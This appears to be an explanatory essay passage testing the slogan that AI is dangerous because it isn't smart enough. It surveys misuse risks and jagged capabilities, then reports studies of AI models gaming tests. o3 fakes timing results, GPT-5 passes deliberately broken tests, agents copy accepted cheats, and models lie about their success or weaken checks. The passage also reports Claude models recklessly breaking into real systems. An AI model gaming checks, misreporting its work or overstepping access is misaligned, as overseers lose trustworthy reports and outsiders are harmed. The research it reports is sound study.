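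In a 2025 essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that both sides spend too long on whether a machine would go rogue. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or harm, and people can't easily get one without the other. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether there is a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap, simple technology that could wipe out humanity, but superintelligent systems would speed up the search for one.

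Nielsen's example of a group that might use it is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. They didn't kill far more partly because they lacked the competence, which AI could supply. Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, but other people can remove the training or build a system without it. Nielsen even worries that work on making AI obedient speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. He takes seriously the reply that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and he expects that to work for a while.

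In Edge's 2014 discussion, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap drones that kill people. He thought it didn't matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them out, so talk of AI was a distraction from controlling the drones. Nielsen agrees that such a device is dangerous whoever sends it, but he thinks AI matters a great deal to how soon somebody invents it.

Improving an AI's understanding wouldn't help with the danger Nielsen raises. A system that understands exactly what a murderous user wants, and provides it, does not have the fault Shane describes.

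### The word "not"

Shane says that AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough, and she denies that it is dangerous because it is too smart. Her examples support the first claim but can't settle the second, because nobody in 2019 had a machine of the kind Bostrom was writing about.

Someone can consistently think that AI is not smart enough now and could be too smart later. Russell believes both, and he opens his case for worrying about superintelligence with social-media algorithms that were already doing harm. Lanier's complaint about distraction is a reason to choose between the two worries when time and money are short, but both dangers could still be real.

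The "not" in the slogan holds for all AI, past and future, only if people never build a superintelligence or if such a machine would be safe. Mitchell argues for something close to the second condition. Shane argued only that such machines were a long way off.

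## Whether the failures shrink as AI becomes more capable

If AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough, more capable systems should be less dangerous. AI has improved enough since Shane's book came out for people to check this. Ordinary mistakes have become rarer in many kinds of work, but capable models still cheat on badly designed tests, and some of the strongest cheat the most.

### From the worm to the Riemann hypothesis

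Shane said AI in 2019 had the brainpower of a worm. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

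The worm comparison was a rough count of neurons, so a proof can't refute it, but neuron counts have turned out to be a poor guide to what a system can do. Claude isn't narrow AI in Shane's sense, since it also writes software and answers questions about almost anything.

Shane's most serious example in 2019 was the Tesla that didn't brake for a crossing truck. Waymo has since found that its driverless taxis had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred the same cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and its cars kept running on city streets. Nearly any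 human driver would know what a line of patrol cars means, so a system that is safer than people on average can still make the kind of mistake Shane describes.

A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because people use a better system more. A program that gets one answer in ten wrong makes 100 mistakes a day if it handles a thousand requests. If its error rate falls to one in a thousand but people send it a million requests a day, it makes 1,000.

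### The giraffe with no spots

In a later interview with Scientific American, Shane agreed that AI had changed a great deal but said it still made the same kinds of mistake, "going back to the very beginning". Her example was a giraffe calf born without spots at Brights Zoo in Tennessee on July 31, 2023, probably the first anywhere since 1972. In *ai vs a giraffe with no spots* on AI Weirdness, she describes showing a photograph of the calf to two programs that answer questions about pictures.

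One of them, InstructBLIP, once correctly replied that the brown coat was rare, but never did so again. When Shane asked whether the giraffe was striped, spotted or plain, the program answered "striped", but it changed its answer to "spotted" when she listed that option first. She got the same range of answers about a calf with ordinary markings, which suggests that the program's answers barely depended on the coat. Shane thought such programs did best on images from their training data, and that training them to give the most likely answer tended to "sand away the unusual".

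Shane called the experiment "entirely unscientific", and it covers two programs from August 2023, so it can't show that today's systems make the same mistake. A correct answer from a newer model wouldn't prove much either, because photographs of the calf have been on the internet since then. Her claim is also only about the kinds of mistakes AI makes, and a kind of mistake can persist even as it becomes very rare.

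Shane gave Scientific American a reason to expect the mistakes to last. She said that text generators are trained to sound correct and that nothing in that training really ties their answers to the truth, so nobody should use them where a correct answer matters. That advice looks too sweeping now that Claude has helped to prove a famous theorem. But Shane approved of AI in drug research, where people test its suggestions in a laboratory, and the Riemann proof was checked just as strictly in Lean.

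Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such check, and Shane thinks fluent answers make people more trusting. She mentioned AI-generated mushroom-hunting books with dangerous advice, and said she hadn't predicted that people would sell them or that there would be a market for them.

### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2019 against fear of superintelligence, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that AI's unhumanlike failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". She calls AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can exceed people at advanced mathematics and still fail at a primary-school problem. In people, skill at one kind of task is a much better guide to skill at similar ones than it is in AI.

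One of her examples is a math problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a little small. The total is 190, because the small ones still count. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with an irrelevant detail like this than on the original versions.

Mitchell also distrusts benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models. GPT-4 did very well on programming questions from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because the earlier questions were in that data. Memorising can't explain the Riemann proof, since nobody had written one before. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from models at least a year older than those of late 2026.

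Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people read too much into such failures. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, so nobody can rank people, octopuses and AI systems on a single scale. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a system has it, either.

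If they are right, "too smart" and "not smart enough" are both too vague to settle much. A Waymo car can be better than people at avoiding crashes but worse at recognising a closed road. It is more useful to ask which ability a system lacks and whether anybody relies on it.

### Stronger programs and flawed scores

Specification gaming is a harder test for the slogan, because greater skill might make it worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for this effect in an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed scores for programs in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They trained each program on a flawed score, then measured how well it did what they wanted. They did this with neural networks of different sizes, the largest between a hundred and ten thousand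 times as big as the smallest.

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short journeys, but the score rewarded a high average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If that car merges, all eleven slow to 50 miles per hour. If it stops, the other ten continue at 60, and the average for all eleven is about 54.5. The smaller networks let the car merge, while the larger ones left it stuck on the ramp.

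With five of the nine flawed scores, more capable programs got worse true results. In four of those five cases the decline was sudden, so a test on a slightly weaker program might have given no warning. The other four scores caused no decline. In the Atari game, for example, one score rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and also earned more real points.

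Pan and colleagues chose the flaws deliberately, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real scores go wrong. But they showed that extra skill can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one. Shane could still reply that these networks weren't smart enough to understand the job, because they had no concept of a commute.

### Models that can recognise their own cheating

That reply is less convincing for language models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, says in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a lack of understanding could explain older cases, such as a program that played a boat-racing game without any general knowledge of what the game represented. Newer models can describe what their designers want and still cheat.

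METR gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks in software and AI research, including writing a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared almost infinitely fast. After o3 planned a cheat like this, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

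How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. On one task it eventually cheated in every run.

METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat, running a single task 20 times with each wording. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs both with the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat." It planned to cheat in 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and in 70 percent when METR said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Twenty runs per wording are too few to conclude much from the difference between 80 and 95 percent, but they are enough to show that a polite request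 didn't solve the problem.

o3 gave its answers about the user's intention after it had produced the plan, so they don't prove that the same knowledge played any part in the choice. METR adds that a model may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair. The cheating was also easy to spot and did little harm. Still, when a model can identify its own plan as contrary to the user's wishes, "it didn't understand" is a poor explanation. The case is closer to the genie that knows but doesn't care.

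In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted cheating without having to guess what a model understood. They altered the tests for programming tasks so that correct code would fail. For instance, if the right answer was 2, a test might require 3. They instructed models to prioritize the written task over the tests, so any model that passed had cheated.

Of eight models tested on programming tasks, the more capable ones generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight, cheated on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects when one expected answer in the tests was wrong, and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer.

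On one set of puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software projects with contradictory tests, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66 percent to 54 percent, but an option to hand the problem to a human brought it down to 9 percent. Zhong and colleagues may have had more success than METR because they gave GPT-5 something else to do when it was stuck, while METR had mostly just told o3 not to cheat.

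Later comparisons of whether stronger models cheat more often have had mixed results. Rogero, writing for MIRI, cites one in which more capable models cheated less. But in METR's 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same tasks in the same way. Rogero finds a clearer trend toward more elaborate cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Models also cheat in ordinary work. The research group Transluce found severe cases of models lying about their success or weakening the checks on them in nearly 2 percent of the real coding sessions it examined.

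### Cheating that spreads

Circumstances can change a model's behaviour without changing its ability. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) gave problems from ImpossibleBench to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke the rule against cheating. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

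An AI reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 percent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

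All these agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so a difference in intelligence can't explain the jump from 7 percent to 94. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test all 84 times that Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. So a capable model can avoid copying cheats, though perhaps not in every setting. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's own experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted.

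### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A model that cheats on a test is at least pursuing something steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether stronger models mostly fail like that or in ways that serve no goal at all. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

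error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always makes the same mistake gets 0, and a model whose errors are entirely scattered gets 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more scattered its errors were. This was only partly because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had more scattered errors.

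The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A larger model can be less consistent by this measure and still have less error overall, because the score is the share of total error that comes from variance. A small model with a total error of 40, of which 10 is variance, scores 25 percent. A larger model with a total error of 10, of which 6 is variance, scores 60 percent, even though its variance and its remaining error are both smaller.

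Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like a machine working steadily toward the wrong goal, which is closer to Shane's picture than to Bostrom's. This also suggests that making models larger won't by itself eliminate erratic behaviour. But their tasks had clear right answers and, in their view, no serious flaw in the training objective. They worry that where the objective is flawed, the consistent error it causes will make up most of the remaining error as better models reduce the other kinds.

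### When Claude entered real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

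Shane's account fits part of this. People had given the models a false impression of where they were, and the models carried out instructions under that impression. A system with better judgment would have taken the contrary evidence seriously and stopped to ask.

It is less clear what kind of judgment the models lacked. They may not have understood that the systems were real, in which case smarter models might do better. Or they may have had good reason to suspect it and carried on because they put the task first. That would be a lack of caution, and getting better at hacking doesn't make a model more cautious. Anthropic's finding that the models "discounted" the evidence fits either explanation, but Anthropic classed the behaviour as misaligned, which is more than a simple mistake.

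Capability mattered just as much, because a much weaker model with the same false impression and the same recklessness would have failed to get in. The incidents resulted from poor judgment, a great deal of skill, and a human error in setting up the tests.
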